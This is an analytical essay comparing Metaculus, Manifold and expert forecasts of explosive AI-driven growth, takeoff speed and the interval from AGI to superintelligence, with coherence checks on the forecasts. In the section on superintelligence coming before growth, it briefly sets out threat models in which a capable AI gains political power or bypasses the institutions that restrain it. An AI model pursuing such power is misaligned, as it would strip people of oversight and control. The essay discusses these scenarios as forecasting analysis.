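Part of the gap comes from adding the median AGI date to the median interval. Both forecasts have long upper tails, so this sum is earlier than the median date of the jump. A rough calculation with the October 2025 quartiles, treating the AGI date and the interval as independent, moves the 25% jump from late 2036 to the early 2040s. That is still more than a decade before the 30% jump, so the different thresholds and groups of forecasters would have to explain much of the gap.

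A better explanation is that the two questions differ in how they account for the possibility that AGI or the boom never happens. In October 2025, the upper quartile for the 30% jump was the year 2123, so forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the jump would come later than that or never. On the interval question, a forecaster who expects no AGI, or no boom, has no obvious number to enter. In January 2025, forecasters on that question put only 5.7% of the probability more than fifty years after AGI. The median of 3.35 years is therefore probably an estimate of the time from AGI to a boom, assuming both happen.

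The forecasts on the date questions are more consistent with each other. Interpolating the October 2025 forecast for the 30% jump gives about a 43% chance that it happens before 2050, the same as the forecast for a four-year doubling. In autumn 2024 the two forecasts were further apart, at just under 50% for the jump and 34% for the doubling.

The forecast date of transformative AI falls in between. The term usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra has defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or 30% instead of 3% a year, if everybody who could profit from it used it. If Metaculus forecasters had a similar definition in mind, the 19 years between transformative AI and the 30% jump in their February 2026 forecasts would be the time it takes to put the technology to use. That would be close to what the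 economists expect, but the transformative AI forecast is unstable. The median on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was June 2037 in mid-2025 and moved almost five years later by October, although only eight more people had joined.

Two other Metaculus questions contradict the date forecast for the 30% jump outright:

- Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) is about the economist's bet that no 30% jump will come before 2043. In September 2025 it implied a 15% chance of such a jump by then. A month later, the date question gave a 25% chance by December 2035 alone, and interpolation gives about 34% by 2043.
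- In June 2026, a sidebar to Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* showed a median of 11.3% for the highest growth rate of the whole century. That makes a 30% year before 2100 less likely than not, but in February the median date for one was 2059.

Manifold traders were more optimistic. In July 2025, a market with the same 2043 deadline and only 30 traders, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, stood at 45%. That was three times the figure that Caplan's question implied two months later.

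In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet on a similar question, staking $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The terms exclude recoveries from recessions and count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

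Four-to-one odds imply a probability of 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the true chance is higher, perhaps much higher if its members expect money to matter less after a boom. Anyone who accepts the newest Metaculus sum, which puts a 25% jump in world output around March 2034, should be eager to take the same side of the bet.

### Could superintelligence come before the growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth may speed up only after a "point of no return", when people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return both result from more capable AI, but they may require different AI abilities and take different lengths of time.

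Faster economic growth requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, new factories, products and robots, and companies that can win customers from established competitors. Gaining political power might require only one very clever system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market. Research tools might improve so quickly that a much more dangerous generation of AI already exists by the time an earlier one has raised growth above 3%.

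In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, described his main expectation while discussing the definition of slow takeoff: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thinks regulation will stop earlier systems from having much effect on output. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if trials and approvals take most of the time. On this view, there is no four-year doubling, and output stays on trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass the institutions that hold it back.

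Christiano replies that a slightly worse AI will probably exist before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the worse one would already transform the economy. Yudkowsky objects that technology that is 95% as good can have far less than 95% of the effect. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but have come nowhere near reaching the moon. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while developers are trying to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly.

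This is a good reason to expect some growth first, since companies already sell each generation of AI as soon as they can. It is a weaker reason to expect a full four-year doubling, which requires the world economy to grow almost 19% a year. If superintelligence follows AGI within a year or two, there may not be time for that doubling, even if businesses adopt every new model immediately.

Kokotajlo also argues from history that European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth only picked up around 1850. A commenter replied that the acceleration was visible much earlier in Britain, where the population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. World population had grown by less than 0.1% a year for most of the preceding two thousand years. Kokotajlo accepted that the industrial revolution supported his argument less than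 he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world output, and considered the share prices of AI companies a better indicator still, though still not a good one.

Metaculus's median forecasts are compatible with superintelligence arriving before explosive growth. Forecasters expect superintelligence 28.1 months after weak AGI, about a year less than the 40 months they expect between AGI and the 25% jump. The jump question may also start from a later kind of AGI, which would widen the gap. In June 2026, forecasters expected world growth of only 4.39% in 2030, with an upper quartile of 6.01%, although their median date for weak AGI was in 2027. The question about growth five years after AGI applies only if people survive, so it would not cover a takeoff that went the way Yudkowsky expects.

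## Do these forecasts amount to expecting a fast takeoff?

Metaculus forecasters mostly don't expect a fast takeoff in the original sense of a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. They give that about a 4% chance. But they give roughly a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will follow weak AGI within a year, which some forecasters now also call fast.

### Minutes, months or decades

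The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in a 2014 book on superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. The table below sorts Metaculus's July 2025 forecast the same way. Bostrom left gaps between the classes, so the table's boundaries at one week and ten years are somewhat arbitrary.

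| Class | Time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Up to a week | 4% |
| Moderate | A week to a year | 28% |
| Moderate | One to ten years | 43% |
| Slow | More than ten years, or never | 25% |

The 4% figure is the least certain, because Metaculus showed only that 1.2% of the probability lay below one day and 25% below 8.2 months. Estimating between those two points with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives 4%, while a straight line gives almost 10%. For the superintelligent oracle, Metaculus's early 2025 figures give about an 8% chance of a fast takeoff and a 23% chance of a slow one.

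The median falls in the moderate class, but that class includes both two-month and eight-year takeoffs, which would require very different preparations. The median of 28.1 months in the newest snapshot is also a poor guide. A government that planned around it would have about a one-in-three chance of getting less than half the time it expected, and a one-in-four chance of getting more than four times what it expected.

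Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. In his model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Effort rises as AI approaches human level, because success attracts money and people. It rises much faster after "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Growth accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

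The guide questions whether crossover is so easy to reach. If Google made searching the internet 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time. Google would then make its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

In AI research, the feedback is now much stronger than that. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. If so, people alone would have made about 59% of that progress, and AI accounts for the other 41%. By this rough measure, crossover comes at a speedup of 2x, when AI contributes as much as people do.

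A takeoff lasting days still looks unlikely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a reply to Bostrom, calls the idea absurd because scientific and engineering projects don't work on such short timescales. Most Metaculus forecasters also seem to consider it unlikely, though not necessarily absurd.

Not everyone defines takeoff speed by duration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines a slow takeoff as continuous, observable progress and a fast takeoff as sudden gains that outpace what outsiders can observe. A two-year takeoff could be slow by this definition, and a ten-year one could include a sudden jump, so the Metaculus interval doesn't show whether forecasters expect a fast takeoff in this sense.

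In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) considers both "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague for measuring takeoff. She suggests measuring how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work.

### Other estimates of the interval

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander estimates the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to each of two milestones. One is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though different systems may excel in different fields. The other is an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories.

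The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a computer simulation of AI research. In the model, takeoff begins with an "automated coder", which can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. It ends with an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far ahead of the best humans as the best humans are ahead of the median professional. Eli Lifland reports the model's output with his own parameters, and his views after adjusting for what the model omits.

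The essay *The Intelligence Explosion* quotes an expert survey that put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty. These figures apparently come from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that was posted in 2025 but is more than ten years old.

Interpolation on a logarithmic scale supplies the percentages in this table that the forecasters didn't give themselves.

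| Forecast | Start | End | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, newest snapshot | Weak AGI | AI as good as the best humans at every task, including physical ones | 32% | 54% | 75% | 2.3 years |
| Astral Codex Ten, geniuses | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% | 45% | 75% | 4 years |
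| Astral Codex Ten, technology | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI able to produce a century of technology in a year | under 25% | 31% | 50% | 10 years |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's model | Automated coder | AI far above the best humans at cognitive tasks | 26% | 43% | – | over 3 years |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's adjusted view | Automated coder | AI far above the best humans at cognitive tasks | 30% | 60% | – | about 2 years |
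| Older expert survey | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | under 10% | about 20% | about 50% | about 11 years |

The recent estimates from Metaculus forecasters, Alexander (for geniuses) and Lifland are surprisingly close. All give a chance between 25% and 32% of a takeoff within a year, even though they use different start and end points. Lifland counts a takeoff of less than a year as fast, so by his standard none of them expects a fast takeoff, but they all think one is quite possible.

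The forecasts depend heavily on how superintelligence is defined. When Alexander replaces "smarter than geniuses" with the technological test, his median rises from 4 years to 10 and his upper quartile from 10 years to 50. He uses the same starting point for both forecasts, so the whole difference comes from the definition.

The older survey gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years, compared with about 47% on Metaculus. Its respondents answered before modern language models existed. They also gave probabilities for only two horizons, two years and thirty years, as did respondents to AI Impacts' later surveys on when AI will be vastly better than humans. Probabilities for the years in between, where most of the recent forecasts lie, therefore have to be interpolated.

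The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about politics. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted they had been unclear about this before. A Metaculus forecaster has to allow for pauses, bans and wars. The AI Futures Project's intervals should therefore be shorter than those on Metaculus, even if everyone agrees about the technology.

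### Newer models and shorter takeoffs

The August update narrowed the AI Futures Project's range from both sides. Very fast takeoffs became less likely because the simulation now included the time companies need to retrain a model before they can benefit from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead also judged that takeoffs of five years or more would be quite unlikely if the simulation included AI's help with designing chips.

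Halstead adjusted for these effects by hand. He randomly chose a maximum takeoff length for each simulation (two years, five years, ten years or no limit), and in a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months. These limits are guesses, but they show which durations he found implausible.

The group shortened its timelines in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its members now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They expect a superhuman AI researcher to come first, and it hadn't arrived when they published on 10 November 2026. Their forecasts therefore imply at least the same chance that progress from such a researcher to expert-level AI across virtually all cognitive tasks takes less than fourteen months.

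Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, has built several models that cover different parts of it. His Full Takeoff Model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective computing power AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. Much of the takeoff in this model happens before AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson doesn't claim that the model describes the period after full automation well. He and a co-author, Houlden, modelled that period separately.

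A simpler "toy model" by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, predicts superintelligence in around a year if a software-only singularity occurs, meaning that AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more hardware. People disagree about whether that will happen. The forecast starts from November 2026 rather than from AGI, so it can't go in the table.

### What happens when the starting points match?

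Weak AGI is the least demanding starting point in the table. A system needs only to pass four tests, while Alexander's AI has to do 90% of all knowledge-work jobs. The Metaculus interval should therefore start earlier than Alexander's, unless the Atari test delays the official date of weak AGI for years. If it does start earlier, measuring from Alexander's starting point would make the Metaculus interval even shorter.

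Suppose AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a third of the way through the period from weak AGI to superintelligence. Counted from that point, the Metaculus quartiles would be about 0.5, 1.6 and 6.5 years, compared with 1, 4 and 10 for Alexander. His median would be 2.6 times the Metaculus median, up from 1.7 times in the table. The chance of a takeoff within a year would rise from 32% to about 41% on Metaculus, while Alexander's would stay at 25%. On this assumption, the unadjusted forecasts agree closely at one year partly by coincidence, because they define the start of takeoff differently.

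The "third of the way" is an assumption. If AI reaches Alexander's starting point halfway through, his median is 3.4 times as long, and if it reaches that point on the same day as weak AGI, the ratio stays at 1.7. Matching the starting points doesn't bring the medians closer in any of these cases.

Metaculus's end point is harder to reach than Alexander's in one way and easier in another, so the difference doesn't obviously explain the gap. Metaculus requires physical skills, which Alexander ignores, but an AI can pass its test by only equalling the best humans, while Alexander requires an AI that is clearly better than geniuses.

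Lifland's adjusted median is also shorter than Alexander's, although his forecast probably starts from an earlier milestone and ends at a later one. It starts with an automated coder, which may arrive well before AI can do most other jobs, and ends with a superintelligence that has to be much better than the best humans. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, so it is odd that he expects the smaller advance to take about twice as long.

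*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, has the widest gap between its definitions of AGI and superintelligence. Its AGI is about as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks. Its superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, in perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI could meet Metaculus's criteria or outperform Alexander's geniuses long before it could replace a whole research field.

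### The case for a short interval

The main argument for a short interval is that AI will improve AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that many models of this process use:

growth of A per unit of time = k × A^r

Here A measures how efficiently AI turns computing power into research, and k is a constant. The exponent r is 1 + λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The faster new ideas get harder to find, the higher β is. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and every doubling of A takes less time than the last. In the equation, A then becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doesn't think anyone expects that to actually happen, but the equation could still describe a large part of A's growth.

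Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it, which is about 0.7 times as long if r is 1.5 and 1.2 times as long if r is 0.74. The AI Futures Project has modeled doublings of the speedup that AI gives to research. In its earlier model, behind AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of its December 2025 model, each would take 1.2 times as long if AI improved only in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

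A small change in this factor has an enormous effect. Suppose that superintelligence is ten doublings away and that the first takes six months.

| Each doubling takes | Total time | Total time if no doubling takes less than two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 19 months | 27 months |
| As long as the last | 60 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 156 months | 156 months |

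The results range from a year and a half to thirteen years, which is not much narrower than the range between the Metaculus quartiles. Two people who agree about the present speed of AI research and the distance to superintelligence could still disagree this much if one of them thinks good ideas run out slightly faster. The full AI Futures model gives a shorter time than the bottom row because it also includes growth in computing power.

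The best reply to the feedback argument is that each trip around the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Somebody has to design, train and test each new AI before it can help with the next. If that always takes at least some fixed time, growth can be extremely fast but can't become infinite at a finite date, no matter how much each generation improves. If each generation brings one doubling, a two-month minimum adds eight months to the fastest case in the table and nothing to the others, as the right-hand column shows. This argues strongly against a takeoff in days but only weakly against one in two or three years.

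The other main argument is that AI researchers can be copied quickly and cheaply. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training human researchers takes years and costs a lot. A company with an AI researcher could increase its number of copies about 20-fold within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Copying could also produce superintelligence even if each AI stayed at human level, because a coordinated organisation of millions of them might outperform any group of people.

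But eighteen copies don't do eighteen times as much useful research, because they may try the same ideas and they have to share computers for their experiments. If λ is 0.5, they speed research up by a factor of about 4.2. That is still a large speedup, but it has to offset the growing difficulty of the research. The argument is most convincing for the period just after AGI, when a company can redirect the computers it already has.

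In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) finds the case for a short interval persuasive. Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Automated research would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030.

### The case for a long interval

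Hardware is the most common reason to expect a long interval. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, catalogues the argument that self-improvement needs specialised computing infrastructure that takes years to build, and that this delay gives society time to respond.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, which together make effective computing power grow about tenfold a year. If nobody could add or improve any hardware, better algorithms alone would take about 2.1 years to produce the same tenfold gain. A hardware freeze would therefore roughly double the time from AGI to superintelligence, assuming that discovering better algorithms didn't require more hardware and that AI didn't speed up the work.

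The best reply to the hardware argument is that AI probably would speed up the work. Lifland adds that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo suspects that a late AGI would lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because so much hardware would have accumulated by then. The AI Futures model gives the opposite result, with faster takeoffs when AGI comes early, but Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right.

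Experiments take time even when hardware is plentiful. A digital researcher that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person still has to wait for a training run to finish, a chip factory to be ready or a chemical reaction to end. Genewein and colleagues also describe an "abstraction barrier": today's models learn from concepts people have already formed, and a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. If superintelligence needs new concepts, AI may have to test them against the physical world, and progress might slow to the pace of laboratory science.

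A more capable AI could get by with fewer experiments by choosing better ones, and could run many of them in simulation. This argument is stronger for software than for biology or manufacturing. It also depends on the end point being forecast. An AI may need few physical experiments to become better than the best programmers and mathematicians, but it can't produce a century's worth of technology in a year without building things.

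Alexander considers a related objection to his technological end point, which is that inventors usually need to tinker with one generation of technology before they can create the next. A hundred years of progress may therefore not fit into one year, however clever the inventor. He replies that technology already advances many orders of magnitude faster than it did in 4000 BC, so large accelerations must be possible. But that acceleration took six thousand years, so it doesn't quite show that progress can speed up a lot in ten years.

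AI's skills are also uneven. Companies can easily train AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to train AI to judge whether a research result will be useful in practice, because feedback is slow and people disagree about the answer. Once AI surpasses human level, people may not be able to judge its answers at all.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates the effect with a modified version of the AI Futures model. If AI's judgement about practical value improves as quickly as its other research skills, the model predicts AI at the level of top experts in every field in June 2027. If that judgement improves only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. One lagging skill therefore adds 20 months, although the "sixth" is an assumption and not a measurement.

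The better argument for a short interval is that uneven skills may delay AGI itself. If AI has to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs before the interval begins, it must already have learned most of the difficult skills, and the rest may follow quickly. Chess and Go, where AI took only a few years to go from beating professional players to beating everyone, are weaker evidence because board games have clear winners, which would lead one to expect fast improvement.

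This reply doesn't work for Metaculus, whose interval can start while AI is still poor at long projects, practical judgement and anything that requires a body. These weaknesses would then lengthen the interval. Forecasters who expect AI to remain uneven should therefore predict a longer interval on Metaculus than they would for Alexander's, even if they agree with him completely about how AI will develop.

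## Do the interval forecasts fit the platforms' own AGI dates?

Metaculus's newest forecasts are barely consistent with each other. Combining the forecast for weak AGI with the forecast for the interval gives about a 43% chance of superintelligence by November 2030, while forecasters give strong AGI a 50% chance by then. The first number has to be smaller, because a superintelligent AI could almost certainly pass the tests for strong AGI. In October 2025 the two numbers were equal, and in the winter of 2022-23 the first was probably larger.

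*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) calls a list of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, nobody can coherently give a 60% chance of rain in Paris tomorrow and a 50% chance of rain in France. Similarly, if superintelligence entails strong AGI, the chance of superintelligence by any given date can't be higher than the chance of strong AGI by that date.

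The entailment doesn't quite hold, mainly because a company could secretly create a superintelligence before anyone had announced a strong AGI. If the superintelligence stayed secret for 50 days, which is the median forecast for how long the first AGI will be kept secret, the limit would loosen by only about one percentage point around November 2030.

### Why the medians don't add up

The median date for weak AGI is 3 September 2027. Adding the median interval of 28.1 months gives early January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for strong AGI, so the forecasts appear to contradict each other.

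*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* raised the same problem around the start of 2024. Its author subtracted the median date for weak AGI from the median date for strong AGI, got 57 months, and asked why the interval question showed only 25.8. The mismatch was even odder than the author suggested, because the 25.8 months were supposed to extend to superintelligence. One reply pointed out that the medians needn't match even if the same people answered all three questions and each person's forecasts were consistent.

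As a made-up example, suppose AGI is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 12 years away, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 12 years after that. Both medians are 2 years, so adding them gives 4. If the two waits are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 years. The median total is 13 years, because either wait can be long and five of the nine totals include at least one 12-year wait.

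The medians do add up if a shorter wait for AGI always means a shorter wait from AGI to superintelligence. The only possible totals are then 2, 4 and 24 years, with a median of 4. Anyone who adds Metaculus's medians is therefore assuming, probably without noticing, that the two waits are always linked in this way.

### Combining the full forecasts

A better method is to calculate, for each possible date of weak AGI, the probability that the interval is short enough for superintelligence to arrive by 8 November 2030. The calculation below assumes that the interval doesn't depend on the date of weak AGI. It also interpolates between the quartiles Metaculus shows, which are 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 for weak AGI and 8.45 and 117 months for the interval.

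For intervals between the median and the upper quartile, interpolation on a logarithmic scale gives:

chance of an interval of *t* months or less = 50% + 25% × ln(*t* / 28.1) / ln(117 / 28.1)

If weak AGI arrives in February 2027, for example, 45 months remain until November 2030, and the formula gives a 58% chance that superintelligence arrives within that time. The table gives this chance for each quarter of the weak AGI forecast, averaged over the quarter.

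| Weak AGI arrives | Typical time left until 8 November 2030 | Chance that the interval is short enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 23 September 2026 | 53 months | 61% |
| 23 September 2026 to 3 September 2027 | 45 months | 58% |
| 3 September 2027 to 1 November 2029 | 29 months | 49% |
| After 1 November 2029 | A year at most, usually none | 4% |

The four rows are equally likely, so the overall chance is their average, 43%. The last row is so low because weak AGI arrives after November 2030 in more than three quarters of that group, which is too late.

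Repeating the calculation for other dates puts the median for superintelligence at about March 2032, more than two years later than the sum of the medians. The combined curve rises by less than half a percentage point a month around that date, so an interpolation error of three percentage points would move the median by more than six months.

The forecasts also pass the test at the two quartiles for strong AGI.

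| Date | Strong AGI by then | Superintelligence by then, if date and interval are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March 2028 | 25% | 21% |
| 8 November 2030 | 50% | 43% |
| October 2036 | 75% | 67% |

The last figure is the least certain, because it depends on how much probability lies far beyond the upper quartiles.

If the snapshot does date from late October 2026, the first row of the earlier table, which represents one quarter of the weak AGI forecast, covers dates that had already passed without anyone announcing a weak AGI. Averaging only the other three rows lowers the chance of superintelligence by November 2030 to 37%, which would leave a wider margin.

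### How long from strong AGI to superintelligence?

The forecasts are coherent, but accepting all of them means expecting superintelligence to follow strong AGI quickly. If there is a 50% chance of strong AGI by November 2030 and a 43% chance of superintelligence by then, there is only a 7% chance of having strong AGI but no superintelligence on that date. If strong AGI has arrived by then, there is an 86% chance that superintelligence has too. The equivalent figures for March 2028 and October 2036 are 84% and 89%.

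Comparing the curves at each quartile gives a rough idea of the delay. The probability of superintelligence reaches 25% about five months after the probability of strong AGI does, 50% about sixteen months after, and 75% roughly seven years after. The last figure depends almost entirely on guesses about the tails.

Manifold's traders expected a much longer delay than Metaculus's forecasters did. In April 2025 they gave a 63% chance of AGI before 2031 and a 33% chance of superintelligence by the same date, which implies only a 52% chance that superintelligence would arrive before 2031 if AGI did. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Manifold's AGI needs no robotics, so it can arrive earlier than Metaculus's strong AGI and leave more progress to be made before superintelligence.

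The robotics test also makes the short delay on Metaculus easier to believe. Today's AI systems are good at exams, programming and conversation, so the date of strong AGI may depend mainly on when a robot can assemble the model Ferrari. By then, AI might have been better than any human at intellectual work for years, and would need only the remaining physical skills to count as superintelligence.

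But a superintelligent AI has to match the best footballers and brain surgeons, or be able to learn to within a week, which is much harder than assembling a Ferrari kit from instructions. It would be surprising if this usually took only a year or so longer. A forecaster who expects a longer delay should expect either strong AGI sooner than Metaculus does or a longer interval from weak AGI to superintelligence.

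### If early AGI means a short interval

The 43% figure depends on the assumption that the date of AGI and the length of the interval are independent. The next table compares it with the figures for the two extremes, in which an earlier AGI date always means a shorter interval or always means a longer one.

| Date | Limit set by strong AGI | Early AGI, short interval | Independent | Early AGI, long interval |
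| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March 2028 | 25% | 36% | 21% | 0% |
| 8 November 2030 | 50% | 54% | 43% | 35% |
| October 2036 | 75% | 70% | 67% | 69% |

If early AGI is always followed by a short interval, the forecasts fail the test at the first two dates, and by a wide margin at the first, where superintelligence would be considerably more likely than strong AGI. The median date for superintelligence would also return to January 2030, the date given by simple addition. If early AGI is always followed by a long interval, the median would be around June 2032.

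Neither extreme is realistic, but a correlation of about 0.3 between the date and the interval is enough to raise the chance of superintelligence by March 2028 from 21% to 25%, which eliminates the margin at that date. The same correlation raises the chance by November 2030 only to 46%, which leaves some margin.

There are good reasons to expect some positive correlation. If AI research is easier than people think, both AGI and superintelligence should come sooner. In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoffs are faster when AGI comes early. Disagreement between forecasters also creates a positive correlation in a combined forecast. Suppose half the forecasters expect AGI in 2027 and superintelligence a year later, and the other half expect AGI in 2037 and superintelligence ten years later. Each group expects only one date and one interval, but in the combined forecast an early AGI always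 comes with a short interval.

A late AGI could instead be followed by a shorter interval. Daniel Kokotajlo suspects that accumulated hardware would make takeoff very fast in that case. The Atari test could produce the same pattern by delaying the official AGI date, which would shorten the measured interval even if progress were no faster.

Disagreement between forecasters probably matters most, because it is large and directly affects both questions. If so, the true correlation is positive, and the newest forecasts are close to the limit in the early years and only a few points inside it by November 2030.

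### The test on older forecasts

The interval forecast fits the AGI dates better in the newest snapshot than in the one from a year earlier. In the last week of October 2025, the median interval was 32.8 months and the median date for strong AGI was June 2033. Metaculus gave a median date for weak AGI of 27 September 2027, with quartiles of April 2026 and May 2031. If the interval is independent of the weak AGI date, these forecasts imply a 50% chance of superintelligence by June 2033, the same as for strong AGI. The chances are also equal, at 25%, for October 2028, the lower quartile for strong AGI.

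Those forecasts left no time between strong AGI and superintelligence in the earlier half of the possible futures. Any positive correlation would have made them incoherent. The margin has since grown, mostly because the median date for strong AGI moved 31 months earlier, which raised the limit. The shorter interval partly offset this by making an early superintelligence more likely.

Only the medians are available for the forecasts in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*. If the curves had the same shapes as in October 2025, the chance of superintelligence by the median date for strong AGI was about 49%. In that case the forecasts were not quite inconsistent, but they left almost no room between the two milestones.

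In the oldest and most striking case, Metaculus's medians were 2027 for weak AGI, 2038 for strong AGI, and about ten months after the first AGI for superintelligence. Taken at face value, these medians put superintelligence about ten years before a system that could pass the strong AGI tests. People had already pointed out the mismatch at least twice, but forecasters hadn't corrected it.

These medians probably date from the winter of 2022-23, because they fall between the medians of late October 2022 and the earlier dates that Leong reported on 24 March 2023. A median can pass the same value more than once, so the dating isn't certain.

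The test requires some guesses about the spread of those forecasts. If the interval forecast was as widely spread relative to its median as it is now, and the upper quartile for weak AGI was 2034, then the chance of superintelligence by 2038 is about two thirds, far above the 50% chance of strong AGI by then. A negative correlation between the AGI date and the interval could in principle make these forecasts consistent, but forecasters would have to believe that an early AGI is usually followed by a very long wait.

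However, the ten months may have come from the question about the superintelligent oracle. The median on the question about superintelligent AI was 41 months in 2022 and about 26 in early 2024, so a dip to ten in between seems unlikely. The test doesn't apply to an oracle, which needs no body and so doesn't entail strong AGI. With 41 months in place of ten, the chance of superintelligence by 2038 is about 55%. That is still above the limit, but the guesses could easily be off by more than the difference.

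Even if the ten months referred to an oracle, the forecasts were odd. Together they would imply that an AI could answer any question better than any human, including questions about robot design, roughly ten years before a robot could assemble a model car.

### An oracle that arrives too late

A second test compares the two interval questions with each other. Both start at weak AGI, so the comparison doesn't require combining dates or guessing a correlation. The oracle should be at least as likely as superintelligent AI to arrive within any given time after weak AGI.

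By March 2026, however, the oracle had the later upper quartile, at 173 months against 124. Interpolating that month's forecasts shows where the order reverses:

| Time since weak AGI | Oracle | Superintelligent AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.4 months | 32% | 25% |
| 34.5 months | 53% | 50% |
| 54 months | 59% | 59% |
| 124 months | 70% | 75% |

The forecasts are in the right order for the first four and a half years and in the wrong order after that.

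*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such errors in AI systems' forecasts with an "arbitrage metric", which is based on how much a bettor could be sure of winning if the forecaster had to accept bets at its stated probabilities. Here, a bettor could pay 0.70 for a share that pays 1 if the oracle arrives within 124 months, and 0.25 for a share that pays 1 if superintelligent AI doesn't arrive in that time. If the oracle arrives in time, the first share pays. If it doesn't, superintelligent AI can't have arrived either, so the second share pays. The bettor spends 0.95 and gets back at least 1.

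The forecasts were already close to this problem in December 2024, although their quartiles were still in the right order. According to Metaculus, the oracle forecast had 16.1% of its probability beyond 360 months, while the forecast for superintelligent AI had an upper quartile of 141.6 months and 10.7% beyond 600 months. The latter figures imply about 15.8% beyond 360 months for superintelligent AI. The two tails were therefore practically equal, even though the oracle's median was less than half as long.

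It makes sense for the tails to be nearly equal, since most of what could delay superintelligence by more than thirty years, such as a permanent ban, would stop an oracle too. The oracle's advantage of not having to learn football matters much less over decades than over months. When two forecasts should be nearly equal, a few new forecasters on one question can easily put them in the wrong order.

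### Consistent people, inconsistent crowds

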